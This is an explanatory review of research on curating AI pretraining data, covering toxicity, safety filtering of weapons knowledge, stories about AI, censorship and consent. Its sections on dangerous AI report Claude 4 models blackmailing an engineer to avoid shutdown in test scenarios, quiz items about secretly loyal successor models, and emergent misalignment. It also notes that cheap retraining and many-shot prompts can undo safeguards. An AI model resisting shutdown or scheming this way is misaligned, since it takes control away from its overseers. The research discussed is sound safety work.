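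Without any correction, the 4chan models were more toxic. On one set of prompts, the model trained on clean text had a toxicity score of 41.4 and the one with 10% 4chan data scored 49.5, where 100 is the most toxic. The team then steered the models, which means finding the internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it writes. Weak steering brought the 4chan model down to 16.3 and barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, and its predictions got noticeably worse.

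The benefit was less consistent in other tests. On a second set of prompts, strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model produced almost the same toxicity and worsened prediction by almost the same amount. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to improve chatbots, gave a much lower toxicity score for the model with 10% 4chan data than for the clean one (27.5 against 38.9). Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gave the two models nearly equal scores. With more than about 10% 4chan data, steering became less effective again.

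Li and colleagues explain the benefit through what they call entanglement. A model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than independent directions, so some of them overlap. If *vᵢ* is the direction for one concept, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept *i* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, over all other concepts *j*

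A value of 0 means that the concept shares its direction with no other concept, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely. If a corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may lie close to those for unrelated concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity also damages those concepts.

In a tiny artificial model, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced that pattern's entanglement. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in one trained on clean data. This result fits the explanation but doesn't measure entanglement directly.

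If these results hold for larger models, the decision to train on 4chan posts would depend as much on how the developer plans to release the model as on the posts themselves. A company that runs its own chatbot can steer every answer, so the posts could improve it. If the company publishes the model for download, users can switch the steering off and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

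This benefit of exposure may not extend to factual knowledge, where some researchers expect filtering to work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced with a placeholder refused these questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered ordinary ones. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

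Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse text with unfamiliar words. Toxic text is harder to learn to refuse because insults usually consist of words that also appear in harmless text.

### Rewriting and labelling instead of deleting

Developers can also rewrite harmful text or mark it as harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team's classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Language models rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as educational text that explains the danger. The team turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into articles on ethics.

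All the models then received the same safety training. Immediately afterwards, they almost never complied with harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data had contained. Differences appeared only after the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but this sort of fine-tuning is known to weaken safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after the fine-tuning.

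| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text therefore made the model somewhat easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. However, the safest documents also cover fewer subjects, and the five-point rise is small compared with the later improvements.

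Those improvements are weaker evidence for keeping harmful text than they may appear, because in every row but the last, new text replaces the originals in the corpus. This is much the same as deleting harmful documents and adding good examples of refusal.

Warning markers, by contrast, leave the harmful text in the training data. The team inserted a special token at random points in each harmful passage so that the model learned to associate the two. When the model writes, software checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and discards the half most likely to produce it. The markers had to be present from pretraining, because when the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

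Li and colleagues tested two older labeling methods, which write a toxicity score or a short warning next to each text. Both reduced toxicity, but weak steering of the 4chan model reduced it further and did less damage to ordinary predictions. The researchers argue that adding artificial phrases throughout a corpus distorts the language a model learns. They did not test Maini's markers, so their results don't show whether those markers or steering works better.

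Rewriting also introduces errors. Maini and colleagues print an example based on a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The trees are not in the original page, and the printed part of the conversation mentions racism but leaves out the place and the year. A model trained on the rewrite may learn that lynching was wrong but learn less about what happened in Duluth. Someone rewriting the nurse's post could keep the warning sign she missed and leave out the amounts, but would have to check that the medical advice was still correct.

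The paper is inconsistent about whether the finished model refuses too much. Its introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but a test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful found none.

The effect of a document can also depend on when the model trains on it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and started safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often gave the most robust models. Starting at the beginning worked better when software also steered the model's answers towards safety.

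### Text that looks harmless

Most filters screen for text that seems harmful. Two findings from 2025 suggest this is not enough, because text that would pass nearly any filter can also make a model behave badly.

Betley and colleagues described the first of these, emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on code with security holes can start to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Any fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures emergent misalignment as the difference in behavior between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code.

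Cloud and colleagues described the second, subliminal learning, in which a model can acquire a trait from another model's text even though the text has no visible connection with the trait. A person checking every line would therefore find nothing to remove.

Both results are about fine-tuning and do not transfer directly to pretraining. A fine-tuning dataset is small and often uniform, and little training follows to counteract it. Any large collection of code contains some insecure code, because programmers often publish it by accident. In a pretraining corpus, this code makes up a tiny part of trillions of tokens, alongside secure code and articles about fixing security holes. The fine-tuning results do not imply that it makes models malicious, and removing it all could leave a model worse at finding security holes.

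Subliminal learning raises a similar doubt about AI-written text, which is now common on the web. But the fine-tuning result concerns text from a single model, and a web crawl mixes the output of many models with human writing. Developers have more reason to worry when they use one model to generate a large part of a corpus, as some do when they rewrite web pages.

The two discoveries weaken the idea that a corpus is safe if every document in it is acceptable. Pretraining may also influence how far later misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in a small artificial world where the researchers control all the data. They varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, trained the model to behave well, and then taught it to misbehave on one narrow task. For a hard task, a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining made the misbehaviour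 spread further. The ratio of the change elsewhere to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The same experiment on full-sized language models would cost far too much, so nobody knows whether the result holds for them.

### Stories about dangerous AI

Novels, news articles and safety research contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text might imitate that behavior when it later plays an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a history of the idea, describes a March 2025 post in which the researcher Alex Turner proposed filtering out such text and giving more weight to positive examples.

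Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both proposals in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, which cut the main corpus by 9.3%. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI misbehaving, and the other's showed it behaving well when faced with the same temptations.

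The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team had based the extra documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503 to check whether any effect carried over to questions the documents weren't based on. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

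| Pretraining text | Questions used for the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random between two answers would pick the bad action half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't indicate a preference for misbehaving. On the held-out questions, the extra bad examples made no difference. After all the models received the same later training, the one given extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, which is similar to Li's explanation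 of the 4chan results.

The good examples still helped after that later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. But the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

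The models were small, and the team trained only one of each kind. Choosing an answer in a two-option quiz also differs from doing something harmful when given the chance. An Alignment Forum post about the study, *Alignment Pretraining*, adds that harmless fine-tuning partly undid the later safety training, so the models drifted back towards their earlier rates. Maini's models showed the same weakness after the mathematics problems.

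In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's much larger Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and did not prepare it for tasks where it could act on its own. They think Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably formed by science fiction. One clue is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

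The team continued training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the team did not remove science fiction from the corpus and retrain, so the role of science fiction remains a guess. A small collection of chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas was more effective than the documents, cutting misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% in a related set of tests.

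Independent confirmation is still limited. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, a post from the group behind Tice's study, says that Anthropic did not describe its work in enough detail to replicate. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments that apply Tice's method to a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI inserted the documents between pretraining and reasoning training to see whether their effect would last and carry over to realistic tasks.

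Geodesic has also tried giving bad examples a context instead of removing them, using a larger model, Nemotron 120B. Young reports that the group trained the model on documents in which AI misbehaves only in a special mode, which a marker switches on, to confine misbehaviour to that mode. Young says the group could control where the misbehaviour spread.

Stories about dangerous AI may also matter less in future. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most real examples of AI in pretraining data are of well-behaved chatbots, and predicts that, if progress is gradual, these examples will shape the next models more than speculation about superintelligence will.

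Present evidence gives little reason to exclude discussion of AI in general. Tice and colleagues got about the same result from good examples whether or not they also filtered. Discussing *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong, the team said it did not expect to recommend such filtering because models would then understand AI much less well. That would make them less useful for safety research and for advising people about AI.

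Tice and colleagues do see a case for removing some technical material. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a detailed account of this monitoring could help a model work out when someone is watching. Safety researchers have good reasons to publish such accounts, and no toxicity filter would flag them.

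## Can dangerous technical knowledge be kept out, and who draws the line?

An accurate, polite page about how a virus spreads will pass a toxicity filter but may still contain something a developer would not want a model to learn. To keep dual-use knowledge out of a corpus, a developer has to filter by subject, but nearly everything written on the relevant subjects is ordinary science.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of such a filter, run by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. It focuses mainly on models that anyone can download, because users can easily retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers reasoned that a model that never learned something dangerous would be hard to misuse even after this retraining.

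O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. It is a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Its makers also collected 24,453 research papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology. The team wanted a model that did badly on the WMDP-Bio questions and as well as before on everything else.

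### How the filter worked

The first stage was a blocklist. Meta's Llama 3.3 went through 15,231 of the target papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general writing. The team then had the model judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk, and dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. Some are very specialized, but the list also includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics".

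A document became suspect if it contained two or more of these terms. About 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million web documents in the main training set (8.42%) did.

In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples rechecked suspect documents. Most of the labelled examples were research papers, which are very different from most web pages, so the team used Llama to rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, and to label about 75,000 suspect web pages. The classifier estimated the probability that each document contained the target knowledge, and the team removed every document above 0.0105, which would include one with only a 2% probability. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

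The filter removed Wikipedia's article on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, which explains how the organizers seeded the teams and mentions that they cancelled the event after one day because of Covid-19. The article must have contained at least two blocklisted terms, presumably because of the pandemic, so it went to the classifier, which scored it above the 0.0105 threshold. To keep the amount of science steady, the team replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the article's replacement was probably an acceptable biology text.

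The same filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false positive rate, and their figures give some indication of how high. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of the main training set, so about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist flagged were, according to the classifier, more likely than not to be acceptable.

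### What the filtered models could still answer

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a separate mixture with more scientific papers and worked examples. They trained one model on all the data. For a second, they removed every document the blocklist flagged. For a third, they did the same in the main training set but used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final mixture, which reduced the share of that mixture removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

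The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first column covers the 868 questions left after the team removed those that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second column, the model did not see the options together and was marked correct when it assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The third is MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on all three.

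| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the final mixture | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may come from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions.

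*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant drop on any of the harmless tests. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction because the score above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, O'Brien's third model showed a 50% reduction when given the answer options. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but both filtered models retained a good deal of the targeted knowledge.

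One reason is that a filter for whole documents misses short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A developer could remove every document with even one suspect phrase, but would lose much more harmless text. Rathi and Radford's medical filter removed individual tokens instead. In the basketball article, a filter like theirs might have hidden the words about the pandemic and kept those about the tournament.

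The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest token-filtered ones did no better than guessing on medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in less related subjects did not. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model.

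Rathi and Radford also tested poor classifiers. Labelling mistakes made filtering less effective, but a stricter cut-off could make up for much of this. The stricter cut-off also removed more harmless text. Few developers will have perfect labels for dangerous material, so the result is encouraging for those willing to lose that extra text.

### Retraining on the missing text

In a retraining test, researchers take a model trained on filtered data, train it further on the kind of text the filter removed, and measure how far it catches up with a model trained on unfiltered data.

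O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the target papers, where a step is one adjustment of the model after a small batch of text. Earlier safeguards, added to finished models, usually failed within a few hundred steps. EleutherAI's blog post about the paper, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. This protection broke down quickly, even when the retraining used only Wikipedia text. Retraining on the same text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

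Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is many more than earlier tests used, but it costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100. "Reverse" is somewhat too strong, since EleutherAI's filtered models never fully caught up with the unfiltered ones. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text is the real obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

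Models of proteins and DNA learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text, and scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Some developers already filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But the missing data is often public, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson warn in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the risk of misuse is greatest for models like Evo 2 that anyone can download and modify.

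Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of exclusion by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the difference grew with model size. But retraining on the missing sequences almost entirely restored performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. For now, the team suggests also controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. They measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

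In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make retraining harder by combining filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, making the model less likely to predict that text. They then measured how many tokens from medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

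With 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to reach the same level on medical papers, about 20 times as many as a model with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model. General performance hardly suffered. But the filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel, so suppression raised the requirement from about one novel to twenty. Retraining to the same level on medical papers did not restore everything, because suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, even after longer retraining.

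These results make document filtering look weaker than *Deep Ignorance* did. Rathi and Radford likewise found that undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The results don't strictly conflict, because the tests measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer expert questions, which would matter more to someone planning an attack. The other two studies measured how soon a model could predict medical papers, which probably depends partly on picking up their style.

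O'Brien (2026), lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, has become more cautious about filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, he writes that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download. He worries that his paper made filtering look too good and that companies may treat it as a complete solution. He gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese developer that said it had filtered data to limit hacking ability in a new Kimi model. O'Brien thought the results on the company's private tests looked weak.

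### Knowledge that arrives later

Retraining takes some skill, but anyone can paste an article into a prompt, and many chatbots can search the web. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but when given it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the text.

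In 2025 the team answered this objection by arguing that a person who can find the right article doesn't need a model to read it. That made sense for chatbots that mostly summarized what they found, but O'Brien now considers it a mistake. He writes that he knows how to code, yet still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a person who already has the right papers could use an agent to work out what to do with them.

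A stronger model might also work out the missing facts. A reader of O'Brien's posts argued that a model trained without bomb-making instructions could still derive them from ordinary physics and chemistry if someone asked for a device with the right properties. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the physics and chemistry too, or make the model worse at reasoning.

If larger models could easily fill the gaps, filtering should become less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured prediction and recall. No model was given hours to reason about a problem, although people now routinely use models that way. Some knowledge should be harder to derive than the reader's bomb, because scientists found it by trial and error in a laboratory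 and no general principle predicts it. It is unclear how much dangerous knowledge is of this kind. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models improve.

### Facts and dispositions

*Deep Ignorance* seems to contradict the experiments in which models trained on some toxic or harmful text became easier to make safe. O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation. A disposition, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text, and some exposure may help it learn what to avoid. A technical fact, however, is precise and appears in few documents, so if a developer removes them, the model can learn the fact only by deriving it.

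To check this, the team attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered web text. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain for misuse than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with enough examples of bad behaviour could get past their safety training. These results fit the explanation, as does Rathi and Radford's finding that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Those models could recognize that a subject was unfamiliar while knowing very little about it.

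The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has filtered facts and dispositions out of the same corpus and tested the resulting models against the same attacks. The experiments on toxic text and on text about AI showed that filtering does change dispositions, but the hypothesis is about whether that change lasts when somebody tries to undo it.

Hacking is harder to classify. Known flaws in particular programs are facts, but finding new ones depends largely on programming skill. A filter might keep out the known flaws without much effect on a model's ability to find new ones. O'Brien has said he wants to find out whether a developer can remove knowledge of cyberattacks without making a model worse at ordinary software work.

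### Who drew the line

Somebody must decide which knowledge is dangerous before a filter can remove it. O'Brien and colleagues write, "We do not confront this challenge here," and explain that they used the existing WMDP-Bio questions as their target. They add that in a real product, any boundary leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

Several parties therefore shared the decision. The six topics and their accompanying papers came from WMDP, the terms came from Llama, and the team chose the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the filter would have removed 2.02% of the final mixture instead of 4.96%. None of them made a separate decision about the basketball article or any other individual page.

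The approach is also circular, because the team built its filter from the papers behind the questions and then used those questions to test the models. A low score shows that the filter removed the information the questions cover, but somebody planning an attack may need different information. Only people with detailed knowledge of weapons could judge how well the questions match what an attacker would need, and they have good reasons not to publish their answer.

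Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. They had no labelled documents to test their six classifiers on, so they had a language model write some, partly by answering WMDP questions. The classifier that did best on this test was a large model given written instructions about what counted as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. When they filtered real web text this way, the trained model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. The smaller classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, worked better alone. The team suspects that harm is too subtle to define in simple instructions. The test documents written by the language model may also have been unlike real ones.

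The other studies chose subjects with clearer edges.

| Study | What the team removed | What decided whether an item went |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Papers behind an existing test, terms chosen by Llama, and a classifier |
| Chen and colleagues | Knowledge about weapons of mass destruction | A classifier trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless |
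| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | A classifier trained on labels that language models helped to produce |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | A classifier's ranking, with the top fifth of the corpus removed |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | A public database that classifies organisms |

Proteins come closest to having a ready-made line, because biologists have already recorded which ones belong to viruses. Maiwald and colleagues still had to define six groups to exclude, ranging from every virus and its close relatives to influenza A alone. They trained models using four of these definitions. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest definition removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. Deciding whether that extra effect was worth the extra loss of data required a judgment beyond identifying each protein in the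 database.

Medicine was a convenient choice because the models were too small to have learned anything dangerous. But the method works whether or not the material is dangerous. The filters removed medical knowledge, which few people think a chatbot should lack, just as they would have removed something worse. Either medical filter would probably have removed the nurse's forum post. O'Brien's blocklist would probably have kept the post, including its list of amounts, because the blocklist targeted virology.

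Outsiders can discuss these choices because the teams published them. Commercial developers rarely publish theirs, although OpenAI has said that it uses such a filter. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that large companies could certainly do this work but are "incredibly secretive". She attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

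### What legitimate science loses

Nearly all dual-use knowledge has more honest users than dishonest ones. People who develop vaccines need to know how viruses infect cells, and hospital staff need to know how infections spread. O'Brien's filter removed documents that would be useful to doctors, including a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics.

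Test scores suggest filtering does little damage. With the blocklist alone, O'Brien's model lost less than two percentage points on general knowledge. When the classifier was used for the final mixture, the loss was almost zero, and the average over four general tests rose. EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. In Anthropic's experiment, aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology scores, but the loss was not significant at the cut-off the team chose.

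These tests are too easy to show whether filtering hinders scientific work. A model that answers 45% of MMLU questions correctly, when guessing gets 25%, is not much use to a virologist even without a filter. The filter is most likely to remove advanced knowledge, which these models were too weak to learn anyway. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn of effects that standard tests would miss. Measuring the harm to science would require filtering the corpus of a model that scientists use and then asking them to work with the filtered version.

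EleutherAI proposes restoring access to the filtered knowledge for people who need it. A filtered model can still use a document it is given, so a company could connect the model to a restricted library when a trusted researcher logs in. The weakness found in the open-book test would then be useful, but only where the company runs the model itself.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has also shown that training can confine dual-use knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, one such training run could produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. The developer would no longer have to deny the knowledge to everyone, but would have to decide whom to trust. A professor at a well-known university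 would presumably get access with little trouble, while a student in a country under sanctions might find it much harder.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A government could use the same methods to keep its own history out of a model. In *Position*, a conference paper, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that people who work on AI safety are unintentionally building tools for censors. Whoever controls the methods can use them for their own purposes, and the methods improve each time researchers make a safeguard harder to get around.

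Ball and Hackemann's main evidence on pretraining comes from China, where a 2023 regulation requires AI output to reflect "core socialist values". They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies begin by removing problematic information from their training data and building a list of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has also developed a corpus of approved text. The effects can spread abroad unintentionally. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, which they attribute to decades of state influence over the text available in that language.

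The filtering method from *Deep Ignorance* could also be used for censorship. O'Brien's team gave a language model a set of papers and asked it for the terms that distinguished them, and a censor could supply banned essays instead and keep the rest of the process. If the hypothesis about facts and dispositions is right, this might work rather well. A massacre is a precise fact with a date and a place, and a developer can remove the documents that mention it if there are few of them. A critical attitude towards the government would be harder to filter out.

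Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop, because criminals and terrorists could do more harm with models that have no safeguards. They ask for independent audits, tests that detect suppressed information, and enough competition to give users a choice of models. They also consider the objection that censors have little need for safety research. A government can ban foreign models, as China has done, and controls on a finished chatbot are far cheaper than retraining it. Filtering is the most expensive method they examine and the one that changes the model most deeply.

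One proposed test for separating censorship from protection counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. A filter for weapons knowledge easily passes the first part, since no human right guarantees instructions for a biological weapon. The second part is harder to pass because it depends on whether anybody outside the company can find out what the filter removed, and users of most commercial models cannot.

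Publishing everything would also be risky. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the documents they had removed, since a ready-made collection would help someone retrain a model on them. Maiwald and colleagues held back their models as well. An auditor bound to secrecy could inspect such a collection and report whether the documents were about virology or politics. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting a developer who shows the collection to nobody.

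## Can developers use only material whose owners allow it?

EleutherAI, one of the groups behind *Deep Ignorance*, released a corpus called the Pile at the end of 2020. It combined 22 sources and became popular with developers who could not afford to collect their own text. One source was Books3, about 197,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser had taken from a pirate library. He wanted independent developers to have the kind of book collection that OpenAI already had. Large companies also used Books3, and Meta included it in the training data for its first Llama model.

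EleutherAI had listed its sources openly, which made the pirated books easy to find. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) mentions the takedown of the Pile as an example of how unlicensed text keeps developers from sharing their data. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded, or models trained on them.

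EleutherAI later helped build the Common Pile, a corpus of text that anyone may reuse. Other developers kept using the web but began to leave out sites that objected. The two policies differ when owners haven't said whether their material may be used. The nurse who posted about the overdose said nothing about AI training, so an opt-out policy would include her post and a permission-first policy would exclude it.

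### What robots.txt can express

Website owners usually object through robots.txt, which dates from the mid-1990s, long before anyone trained chatbots on web pages. A well-behaved crawler fetches the file first, looks for the lines under its own name and follows them. A forum that wanted to keep out OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and to keep all other crawlers out of its members' area could write:

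```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

The single slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk for any crawler that the file does not name. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, would therefore follow the second rule. It could save the forum's public posts, and any developer, including OpenAI, could then get them from Common Crawl's archive. To prevent this, the forum would also have to name CCBot and every other crawler it wanted to refuse. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143 crawler names that website owners had once allowed but have banned since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

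Keeping such a list up to date is hard, and the results are uneven. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined the largest websites in C4 for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Sites with 25.9% of the text had banned OpenAI's crawlers completely, but sites with only 4.1% had banned Meta's. This is probably because owners had heard more about OpenAI, rather than because they minded Meta so much less. Some owners had also tried to ban Anthropic's crawlers but listed names that Anthropic did not use.

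An owner cannot use robots.txt to set conditions, such as allowing research but not commercial training, or allowing training for a fee. A website's terms of service can set such conditions, but most crawlers ignore them. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% to 55% of the text in three large corpora came from sites whose terms restricted its use in some way. Most of these terms were general restrictions on crawling, commercial use or redistribution, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Developers would lose about half of each corpus if they had to obey all these terms, but if they had to obey only robots.txt, they could use text that its publisher has forbidden them to copy.

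A robots.txt file also applies to web addresses, not to pieces of writing, so if another site republishes an article, that site's file governs the copy. Robots.txt also cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that many scrapers obey only some instructions.

### How many owners object

Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024 to track objections over time. They studied about 14,000 websites whose text is in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, including the largest sites in each corpus and a random sample of the rest. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely banned at least one of a list of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

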